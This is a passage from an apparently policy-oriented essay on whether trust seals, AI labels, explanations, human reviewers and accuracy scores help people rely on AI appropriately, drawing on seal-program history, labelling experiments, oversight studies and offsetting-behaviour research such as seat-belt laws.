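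In its reply, TRUSTe also addressed four sites that Edelman had singled out. It said that two had left its programme and that it had listed another as a member by mistake. Edelman answered that the two that left had carried the seal for at least 8 and 13 months, and that their practices had been bad all along.

A rival seal from BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau network, was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to their local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and pass a detailed evaluation. Of the 287 BBBOnline members in the data, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if they had matched the rate for other sites. That difference is small enough to be chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnline members were estimated to be more likely than other sites to be untrustworthy, though that could also be chance. The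 data therefore show that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's clear problem, but not that its seal was a good guide to which sites were trustworthy.

Strictness also kept BBBOnline small. It had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants. A certifier that depends on fees may lose most of its business if it checks applicants carefully.

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year, but according to the FTC it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC (2015) finalized the settlement the following March with an order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. For years, visitors had seen the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had done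 the yearly check.

Although the case involved old websites and an AI certifier could be much stricter, any voluntary AI seal has the same problem of who applies, since the makers of weak products may want it most. A compulsory mark such as the CE mark avoids this problem because every maker of a covered product needs it. But a mark that all lawful products carry can't help a buyer choose between those products. It justifies trust only as far as the checks behind it keep bad products off the market, as the regulator's veto does in Carpenter and colleagues' approval model.

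### Marks that people misread

Even an accurate mark can mislead people who think it means something else. Web browsers long displayed a padlock to show that a site's connection was encrypted, so that outsiders could not read what visitors typed. Many people thought it meant the site itself was safe. But fraudsters can encrypt their connections too, so the padlock was almost no evidence that a site was honest. A customer's card number could be hidden from outsiders and still reach a thief who ran the site. Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly because people misunderstood it.

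Tausch and colleagues describe an older example from Houston and Taylor's (1999) research on a seal called WebTrust. The seal certified an online shop's business and security practices, but it raised customers' expectations of the shop's products.

People can make similar mistakes with AI labels because "trustworthy" can mean many things. A symptom checker, for example, could store its users' data securely and still give them the wrong diagnosis. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven said that its security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only 2 said the same of "fair user interaction". Some wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label did not cover, and worried that this omission could lead to "blind trust".

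People also misread official approval, even when the regulator demands evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use, so an approved drug may have modest benefits or serious side effects. In *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported that many Americans believed the FDA approved only extremely effective drugs, or only drugs without serious side effects. Approval is evidence that a drug works, so these people were right to trust approved drugs more than untested ones, but they trusted them too much.

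Schwartz and Woloshin found that briefly explaining what drug approval leaves uncertain led more people to choose the drug with better evidence.

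## What notices, explanations and human reviewers do to reliance

AI laws often require notices that AI is involved, explanations of how a system works or where it fails, and human reviewers to check its output. Any of these could help people tell good output from bad, as Schwartz and Woloshin's explanation did with drugs. But each could instead make people follow the output more often, or less often, whether it is good or bad.

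If users of the symptom checker discussed earlier took their rare complaints to a doctor instead, they would avoid 40 of the app's 60 wrong answers but lose 60 of its 240 right ones. If a vague warning made them ignore one answer in four, whatever the complaint, they would lose just as many right answers but avoid only 15 wrong ones.

### Notices that AI was involved

The notices that Article 50 of the AI Act requires for chatbots and deepfakes don't show whether a claim is true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as giving people a category but no evidence about the item itself.

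In a Chinese experiment from 2024, 433 people used a five-point scale to rate the credibility of eight popular-science posts that GPT-4 had written about food and health. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that fact-checkers had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red label warning that AI had generated it.

According to the experiment's estimates, people rated the accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than the false ones when neither had a label. The label lowered ratings of the accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised ratings of the false ones by about 0.71, so on average people could no longer tell the two apart.

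The researchers suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which made the false posts more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining things, which made the accurate ones less believable. A simpler possibility is that the red warning distracted people from the text, which would also bring the ratings of false and accurate posts closer together. Eight posts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the rise in belief in false posts is unusual, since disclosure more often lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a set of 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less.

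Labels don't always change how persuasive a text is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 Americans read a short argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The arguments moved support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly whether a label credited AI, credited a human expert or was missing, although 92% of participants said they believed the label. Responding similarly in all three cases may have been reasonable, because the researchers had corrected the errors in the texts.

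A larger experiment varied the origin of an image independently of the truth of the claim beside it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked them whether they believed the claims. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each group were true. Some participants saw no labels. The others saw labels on AI-generated images, but the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts for some of them.

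| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | People believed it less | People believed it less |
| Human-made image | No clear change | People believed it more |

Labels improved people's judgments in only one of the four cases, false claims with AI-generated images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when they were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. In two other cases, labels made people's judgments worse. People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

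The researchers also scored how well people separated true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with the average scores would have believed about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that labels did not help.

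In fairness to the participants, real feeds may differ from the experiment, where the label was useless as a guide to truth because exactly half of the claims with AI-generated images were true. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking sites, so they wrote new captions for false posts. Fact-checkers mostly look at suspicious posts, so their sites are a skewed sample. But if AI-generated images accompany falsehoods more often than photographs do, readers are right to be warier of labelled posts, by the same reasoning that applies to seals. The label will become a poorer guide as more people illustrate true stories with AI.

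### What people infer from a missing label

Labels work better when people use them to judge whether an image is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each and asked whether the events pictured had happened. Six posts had news photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

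Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no detectable difference, so people seem to have read both labels as a general caution.

Seeing labels also led people to rate unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which made those ratings more accurate because the events were real. It was 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could be chance. So labels helped people tell fakes from photographs in this experiment, although they may have made the unlabelled fakes a little more convincing.

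The unlabelled fakes matter because they are common. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) checked posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated content with standard machine-readable marks, the platforms labelled 61% of it. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes does not solve this problem, because it exempts people who post in a purely personal capacity.

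We can use the German results to estimate what share of fakes platforms must label to lower belief in fakes overall. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091, and labels elsewhere in the feed raise belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.019, the average for all unlabelled images. The share must then exceed about 17%, since 0.019 ÷ (0.091 + 0.019) is 0.17. If platforms label 33% of fakes, belief falls, but by less than a fifth as much as if they labelled every one.

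This estimate assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same as more fakes get labels. It could grow, because people have more reason to trust an unlabelled image when they think platforms catch most fakes. Even so, the results support labelling deepfakes as widely as possible. They offer much less support for using notices on chatbots to help people judge the advice they get. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually knows she is using AI, but she needs to know how often it is right about rashes.

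### Explanations and stated limits

In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Explanations still look more promising than notices, because a person who can follow an AI's reasoning might spot its mistakes, but an explanation can also persuade people without giving them a way to check the claim.

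A more direct approach is to tell people what the system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), with 418 people in Britain and an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with the AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced it. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a bonus.

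Before the task began, the researchers gave five groups of participants different introductions. The first group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. The second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unsure, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same.

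Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the effect was small and inconsistent. The warning had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues had expected stated limits to calibrate trust best, and they say the results only partly confirmed this.

The kind of warning may explain why it did so little. Learning that blurred photographs can confuse the AI doesn't help much if none of the 15 photographs looks blurred. A warning that the AI often misses melanoma on dark skin, say, would tell people which predictions to doubt. (This is an invented example, and the experiment did not test anything like it.)

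People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Nobody told them which predictions had been right, so they had little to learn from.

Participants saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction they read. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the same thing could happen if nobody noticed. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, and the AI is right 60% of the time on one set and 90% on another. The gap is 10 points for everyone who saw the first set and 20 for everyone who saw the second, so the set explains all of the variation in the gap. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which is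 a better clue to whether people noticed.

The experiment also measured only ratings. Nobody had to decide whether to see a doctor, and people might think harder about a warning if the mole were their own.

Some designs have done better. Ventura and colleagues describe earlier research in which people overrelied on AI less often if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. This gives them something to compare the advice with, but it takes time, so it suits a radiologist better than someone choosing a film. Matching the style of an explanation to the model's confidence also helped in an experiment mentioned earlier. A system could comply with a law that merely requires an explanation without using either design.

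### Human reviewers

A trained reviewer may be able to spot AI mistakes that users can't. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems.

The best-known objection comes from Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask. They often defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and they also override its good advice. He argued that the policies therefore do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the reviewer as a safeguard, so the public gets a false sense of security and nobody fixes the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the reviewer.

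Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many honest claims as fraud. Critics might have stopped the purchase if the office hadn't promised that a caseworker would check every flag. The caseworker has four minutes for each case and can't see the data behind the score, so she approves nearly every flag. Her review gives claimants little protection, but promising it may have helped the office buy the software.

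Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the decision. Most oversight rules only require an agency to show that a reviewer exists.

Recent evidence supports his doubts about what reviewers can catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, a defect made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, the code passed the checks but had a hidden defect, such as an error in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

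They readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

Skill and time made more difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

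A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, people reviewing a system that is usually right would be less careful during most of their work, because most of it follows a long run of correct output.

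### The case for keeping a reviewer

Catching 39% of hidden defects is much better than catching none. Green's second claim, that oversight policies legitimise bad systems, therefore depends on what would happen without the reviewer. Even a mediocre reviewer helps if the welfare office would have bought the same software anyway, but she may do harm if the purchase was approved because of her. At a 39% catch rate, claimants would be worse off only if the system made at least about 65% more errors than the one the office would otherwise have used. The weakest part of Green's argument is that nobody seems to have measured how often a promise of human review changes which system an agency buys.

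The best argument for oversight is that other safeguards also miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can act in too many ways for anyone to test them all before release. Some mistakes can be found only while the agent is working, so someone has to be able to stop it. The paper also warns that reviewing finished output is not enough, and it recommends involving people while the agent is still acting.

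Laboratory results may also understate what reviewers can do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A programmer at work knows her own project, can ask colleagues and has to deal with the bugs she misses. But she also has deadlines and may be checking her fortieth piece of code that day.

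Trained experts sometimes use AI advice well. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which endoscopists sensibly combined an AI's advice with their own judgment. It also describes radiologists whose decisions improved when the AI was certain, but who failed to adjust properly when it was unsure. This exception is worrying because hospitals need radiologists most in uncertain cases.

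Lawmakers therefore need to decide what kind of review to require for which decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements. A person who approves every decision has the most control, but she is slow and starts approving decisions without proper scrutiny when the work piles up. Someone who watches the system and steps in when needed can cover far more decisions, but her attention fades. Someone who reviews only overall results can cover the most, but she finds out late that a particular person has been harmed. The paper recommends combining the three and reserving individual approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

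Better AI design can also reduce the amount of work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. Presumably the second system gave better signals about which work needed checking. A rule that required such signals would help reviewers more than a rule that only required a reviewer, but the public would hardly notice it.

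### Accuracy scores in a market with bad AI

Erlei and colleagues' own experiment, the simulated AI market mentioned earlier, gives the clearest example of a disclosure that helps people choose well. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they immediately learned whether the answer was right. They earned about $0.10 for each right answer.

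Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. That is far worse than tossing a coin, so the experiment exaggerates how much people gain by avoiding bad systems. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, and others also saw a test accuracy score for each system.

Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because they did well on tests despite doing badly on real cases. AI makers can cause this by training a system on poor data that happens to resemble the test. The table gives the share of right answers a person could expect from a system chosen at random from the whole group, and from one chosen at random from those with high scores.

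| Bad systems out of ten | Right answers, any system | Right answers, high scores only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Earlier research suggested that people would get about 55% right on their own. They should therefore use the AI in the market with three bad systems whether or not they see scores. With six bad systems, they should use it only if they see scores. With nine, they should decide for themselves either way, because even a system with a high score is usually bad.

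Without scores, people did not adjust nearly enough, using AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds, despite immediate feedback. This suggests that experience may not correct people's trust in products whose mistakes are harder to see.

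Showing the scores changed which systems people used but did not significantly change how often they used AI. They picked bad systems less often in all three markets. They got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when the market had three bad systems, and about 0.8 more when it had six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, as we would expect when three of the four high-scoring systems are bad.

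Showing people the score reduced mistakes in two of the three markets. But people delegated about as many decisions as before, so a regulator who judged the score by its effect on uptake would call it a failure. People who saw scores in the market with six bad systems did about as well as people without scores in the market with three, so the disclosure roughly made up for twice as many bad systems.

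Another 30 people, all in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data. Together, the two scores identified the one good system with certainty. These people used AI more than those who saw no scores, and got about three more answers right out of ten. But they delegated 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time and very few people could have matched it. If they had delegated everything, they would have got about five more answers right out of 30.

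Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, preferred to stay in control, or still distrusted AI. With only ten cents at stake per answer, some may also have enjoyed making the decisions themselves. People can know exactly which system is good and still use it too little, so underuse is a real problem that a rule could aim to solve by raising trust. But a seal or publicity campaign that increased delegation to all the systems would have been a poor solution in this market, because nine of the ten gave the wrong answer 85% of the time.

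The accuracy score worked because it was true, it differed between good and bad systems, and people could act on it by choosing another system. Real disclosures often lack one of these features. A maker can choose a flattering test, and a patient whose hospital uses a single diagnostic tool can't switch to a better one, although the hospital can. Users also can't tell from a score for a whole system which of its answers are wrong. If a symptom checker showed its accuracy separately for common and rare complaints, users would have a better idea of when to see a doctor instead.

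## How a change in trust changes total harm

A safety rule can change how often a system is wrong, how much people use it and how often they check its output. All three affect how many errors get through:

uncaught errors = uses × error rate × share of uses left unchecked

Suppose patients use a diagnostic app 1,000 times a year. It is wrong 10% of the time, and they check half of its answers with a doctor. The app makes 100 errors, and 50 go unchecked. An official mark then reassures the patients, who start checking only 20% of the answers. The app still makes 100 errors a year, but 80 now go unchecked.

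| | Error rate | Share checked | Uncaught errors in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Mark that only reassures | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Improvement that also reassures | 6% | 20% | 48 |
| Same improvement, unnoticed | 6% | 50% | 30 |

A rule that improves the app and reassures people about it may reduce harm very little. The rule in the table removes 40% of the app's errors but only 4% of the uncaught ones. If patients check only 20% of the answers, the error rate has to fall to 6.25% to keep them as safe as they were without the rule. The same improvement prevents far more harm if nobody notices it, which is a point in favour of hidden measures.

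But checking less also saves time. With the mark, patients make 300 fewer checks and miss 30 more errors, or one for every ten checks saved. If each check takes five minutes, they save 50 minutes per extra error. That saving justifies missing a misspelt street name but clearly not a missed cancer.

The formula also assumes that a check always finds the error. The programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code fixed only about four in ten hidden defects. If patients' checks were no better than that, 80 errors would go undetected before the mark and 92 after it. The mark would do less damage because the checks it discouraged would have caught fewer errors. An error rate of 8.7% would then be low enough to offset the lost checks.

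### When wary people have a worse alternative

Reassurance can also reduce harm by persuading people to switch to a better system. Suppose some patients distrust the app and use an old symptom guide that is wrong 15% of the time. They check half of its answers, so they miss 75 errors in 1,000 uses. If they switched to the app, which is wrong 10% of the time, and still checked half the answers, they would miss only 50. But if the reassurance also cut their checking to 20%, they would miss 80, more than with the guide. They gain from switching only if they still check more than a quarter of the app's answers.

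A public mark reaches both wary people and existing users. If each group accounts for 1,000 uses, 125 errors slip through before the mark. Once everybody uses the app, the app makes 200 errors, so the mark reduces harm only if people check more than 37.5% of the answers. If the wary group accounts for just 200 uses, people have to check more than about 46% for harm to fall, because the mark then attracts few new users but makes many existing users less careful.

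Raising trust therefore makes most sense for a good system that few people use. Chatbots are a poor candidate, since two thirds of respondents in the Melbourne survey already used AI regularly. A reliable diagnostic tool that patients refuse would be a better candidate.

### How much people relax

The fall in checking from 50% to 20% is invented, and people may relax much less than that. Economists call it offsetting behaviour when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. They have studied it most in cars.

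The United States introduced its first car safety rules in 1966, requiring seat belts and other devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that drivers had taken more risks since then. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead says Peltzman concluded that the rules saved people inside cars, but that more deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain.

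Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work", and later research mostly found less offsetting. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully, although belts saved fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

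*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), the most recent and most thorough of these tests, compared American states from 1983 to 2019 as they adopted seat-belt laws at different times. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. That figure includes any extra deaths in vehicles from riskier driving. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in the main analyses, but they did in a few alternative versions, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so a small offset remains possible.

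Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, warn that most research on car safety cannot answer such questions. Crash tests leave out drivers' reactions, and police reports omit crashes that drivers avoided. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the seat-belt studies that compare whole states. Maheshri and Winston also cite their own earlier work, in which riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes, so the size of the offset probably varies by device.

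How well a device works also matters. Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%. To cancel that benefit, belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often. If a device cut the risk by only 5%, an increase in crashes of just over 5% would be enough. So offsetting is most dangerous when a measure reassures people much more than it protects them, as security theatre does.

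### Medicine caps and spillovers

In 1972 the US government began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1984 that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that children's poisonings from other painkillers rose. He thought some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, while others trusted "child-proof" bottles and put them within children's reach. In his view, parents had also become less careful with medicines that didn't have the caps.

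Other evidence casts doubt on Viscusi's claim that the caps achieved nothing for aspirin. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared poisonings before the requirement with those two to three years later, and estimated that the caps had cut the number of young children swallowing baby aspirin by 45% to 55%, and other aspirin by 40% to 45%. Some of the decline in a simple comparison like this may have had other causes. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* allowed for changes in how much medicine people used and for the general fall in accidental child deaths, and still estimated that the caps had saved about 700 children.

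His point about other medicines may also apply to AI. Suppose patients ask medical apps 1,000 questions a year, and a law reduces the apps' error rate from 10% to 6%. If patients then check 20% of the answers instead of half, uncaught errors fall from 50 to 48. The same patients also ask a general chatbot 1,000 questions a year. The law does not cover the chatbot, which is still wrong 10% of the time. If the law leads patients to check 40% of the chatbot's answers instead of half, its uncaught errors rise from 50 to 60. Total uncaught errors then rise from 100 to 108.

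Limited evidence suggests that people relax around AI. The programmers seemed to check less carefully after seeing correct code. In the experiment on bacterial infestations, certification made people slightly less vigilant at first. Neither result shows that an official mark would cut checking by more than half.

AI users might still relax more than drivers do. A driver who takes more risks may be killed, which gives her a strong reason to stay careful. A manager who stops checking a hiring tool puts other people's careers at risk instead.

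### How developers respond when users stop checking

The calculations so far assume that users can't affect the error rate. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy others who are doing well. It defines trust as a behaviour, checking less often, rather than as the attitude Lee and See meant.

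In the model, a user and a developer deal with each other over many rounds. The developer offers either safe AI, which costs extra to make, or unsafe AI, which brings a penalty. Users follow one of five strategies:

- always use the AI and never check it;
- never use it;
- check every round, and stop using it after finding that it was unsafe;
- do the same until the AI has been safe for several rounds, then check only now and then;
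- check every round until the AI has been unsafe for several rounds, then give up on it and check only now and then.

The paper's main example has ten rounds. A developer earns 4 units in each round that somebody uses its AI, and safety costs 0.5. A user gains 4 from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. The table shows the developer's average profit per round when the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1.

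| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| User who never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| User who checks every round | 3.5 | 0.39 |

The unsafe developer earns 3.9 from the checking user in the first round and nothing afterwards. On these figures, if everyone at least tries the AI, unsafe AI is more profitable than safe AI only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a fairly small minority who check can protect everyone else.

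But nobody wants to be in that minority. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.5, a user who always checks safe AI gains 3.5 a round, while one who never checks gains 4. People who copy successful users therefore stop checking, and this full trust lets developers profit by cutting corners and shifting the risk onto users.

A low cost of checking can prevent this. In simulations with the weak penalty, it led all developers to make safe AI. At a cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled: users checked less, developers became careless, and users began checking more again. At a cost of 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users eventually abandoned AI. In another version, where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safe AI survived at a cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. The exact thresholds depend on how users and developers learn, but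 high checking costs led to unsafe AI in both versions.

Bashir and colleagues also worked out which simple outcomes can last. Everyone can go on using safe AI if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. If the penalty is lower than that cost, everyone can go on using unsafe AI, as long as it leaves them better off than no AI. If unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI, a market with unsafe AI that nobody uses can also last.

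There is some support for aiming to raise trust, because a market can stay stuck like this even when penalties are high. Developers won't pay for safety without customers, and customers won't come while the AI is unsafe. Suppose the penalty is 1 and every user either always uses AI or never does. By the model's payoffs, developers prefer to make safe AI once more than half of users adopt it, and users prefer to adopt once more than a sixth of developers are safe. A campaign that persuaded most people to try AI could therefore move the market to safe AI that everyone uses. With a penalty of 0.1, the same campaign would only bring more customers to developers of unsafe AI.

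Bashir and colleagues argue that users must not trust AI fully. Their results support a narrower claim, because full trust does no harm in the model if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In practice, a penalty deters only if somebody is likely to catch the violation. If a violator has a 5% chance of being caught, a fine of 5 averages 0.25 per violation, half the cost of safety. Somebody therefore has to check, but this could be an inspector or a journalist instead of the user.

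The model uses no data on real people, and it assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe. The harms of some products, such as hiring tools, are hard to notice, so even users willing to check would put little pressure on developers.

If developers respond as the model predicts, the reassuring mark is worse than it first appeared. Suppose they let the app's error rate rise from 10% to 15% once patients check only 20% of its answers. Patients then miss 120 errors, compared with 50 before the mark.

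### Laws as placebos

The case for reassurance is strongest when people exaggerate a risk. The law professor Amitai Aviram argues that a law can have a placebo effect, correcting people's mistaken idea of a risk even if it does little to reduce the risk. People who fear something too much give up things they would enjoy or benefit from, so society gains when their fear subsides. Politicians gain too, because they can take credit for the apparent fall in risk. Aviram calls this "bias arbitrage", after the practice of profiting from price differences between markets.

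Aviram doubts that people would believe it if they were simply told that the risk is small, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Legal expert says laws often follow when public's fears exceed reality*. Politicians sound dismissive when they say the public is scared of something imaginary, but credible when they say they have just passed a law. His main example is the tighter airport screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he thinks calmed an excessive fear of hijacking and brought people back to flying.

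Aviram does not recommend placebos for every risk. People already underestimate the danger of driving, so praise for new airbag rules could make them more reckless. A law can also alarm people about something they had not worried about before. He compares this to finding a piece of glass while walking barefoot in the yard. You pick it up, and then wonder how much more there is.

Bruce Schneier has defended some security theatre for similar reasons. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward where babies wore electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carried them through the door. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States over 22 years, which, with some 4 million births a year, is a risk of about 1 in 375,000. The risk had fallen sharply by the time he wrote, mostly because hospitals had taught people how to prevent abductions. The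 risk of a baby dying in infancy was 1 in 145, about 2,600 times higher. Schneier thought the bracelets were mainly meant to let mothers relax while staff took their babies away for tests.

The bracelets are a good case for reassurance, because they are cheap, the fear is painful and a calmer mother does not put her baby in more danger. They are also not pure theatre, since the alarm might stop a kidnapper. Schneier makes a similar argument for the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after some notorious poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner could get past the seal with a syringe, but such poisonings were so rare that shoppers were right to feel safe. He even thought it was probably right to station National Guard troops with unloaded guns in airports, because they reassured people about flying.

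Schneier adds that security theatre is usually a bad trade-off, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer. Reassurance can also be expensive, as it was when governments tested healthy cattle for mad cow disease.

For AI, the placebo argument is strongest where people refuse a system that is better than their alternative. They often did this in the simulated AI market, even when they could identify the good system. But someone first has to show that a system is good, and for many uses of AI the risk is too uncertain to say that the public exaggerates it.

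### Did airport screening bring people back?

Aviram's airport example implies that screening should have increased flying. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) tested whether it did. In 2002, government employees took over passenger screening from private firms, and airports began screening all checked bags. Because airports made these changes at different times, the researchers could compare passenger numbers at airports that had already changed with numbers at those that had not.

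Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of less than 500 miles from those busy airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, it reduced passenger numbers by about 16%. The government takeover of passenger screening had no clear effect on these numbers.

The likely cause is inconvenience. At most airports, passengers had to carry their own bags to a screening area and wait. The number of passengers changing planes, who did not have to do this, did not fall. Changes in fares or flight schedules did not explain the decline either. Blalock and colleagues estimated that an extra half hour would raise the total cost of a typical one-way trip, counting the traveller's time, by 3.8%. Earlier research suggested that demand falls by at least 1.6% for each 1% rise in cost, which gives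 a fall of about 6%. In simulations in *An Assessment of the Impacts of Inspection Time*, airlines' share of travel on the routes studied was 32% when airport inspections took about two hours and 49% when they took ten minutes.

Passengers may still have felt safer. In a 2004 poll released by a union of government employees, 59% of respondents said they felt safer with government screeners than with private ones. The study measures the combined effect of confidence and inconvenience, so screening may have reassured people but still deterred more of them from flying than it attracted.

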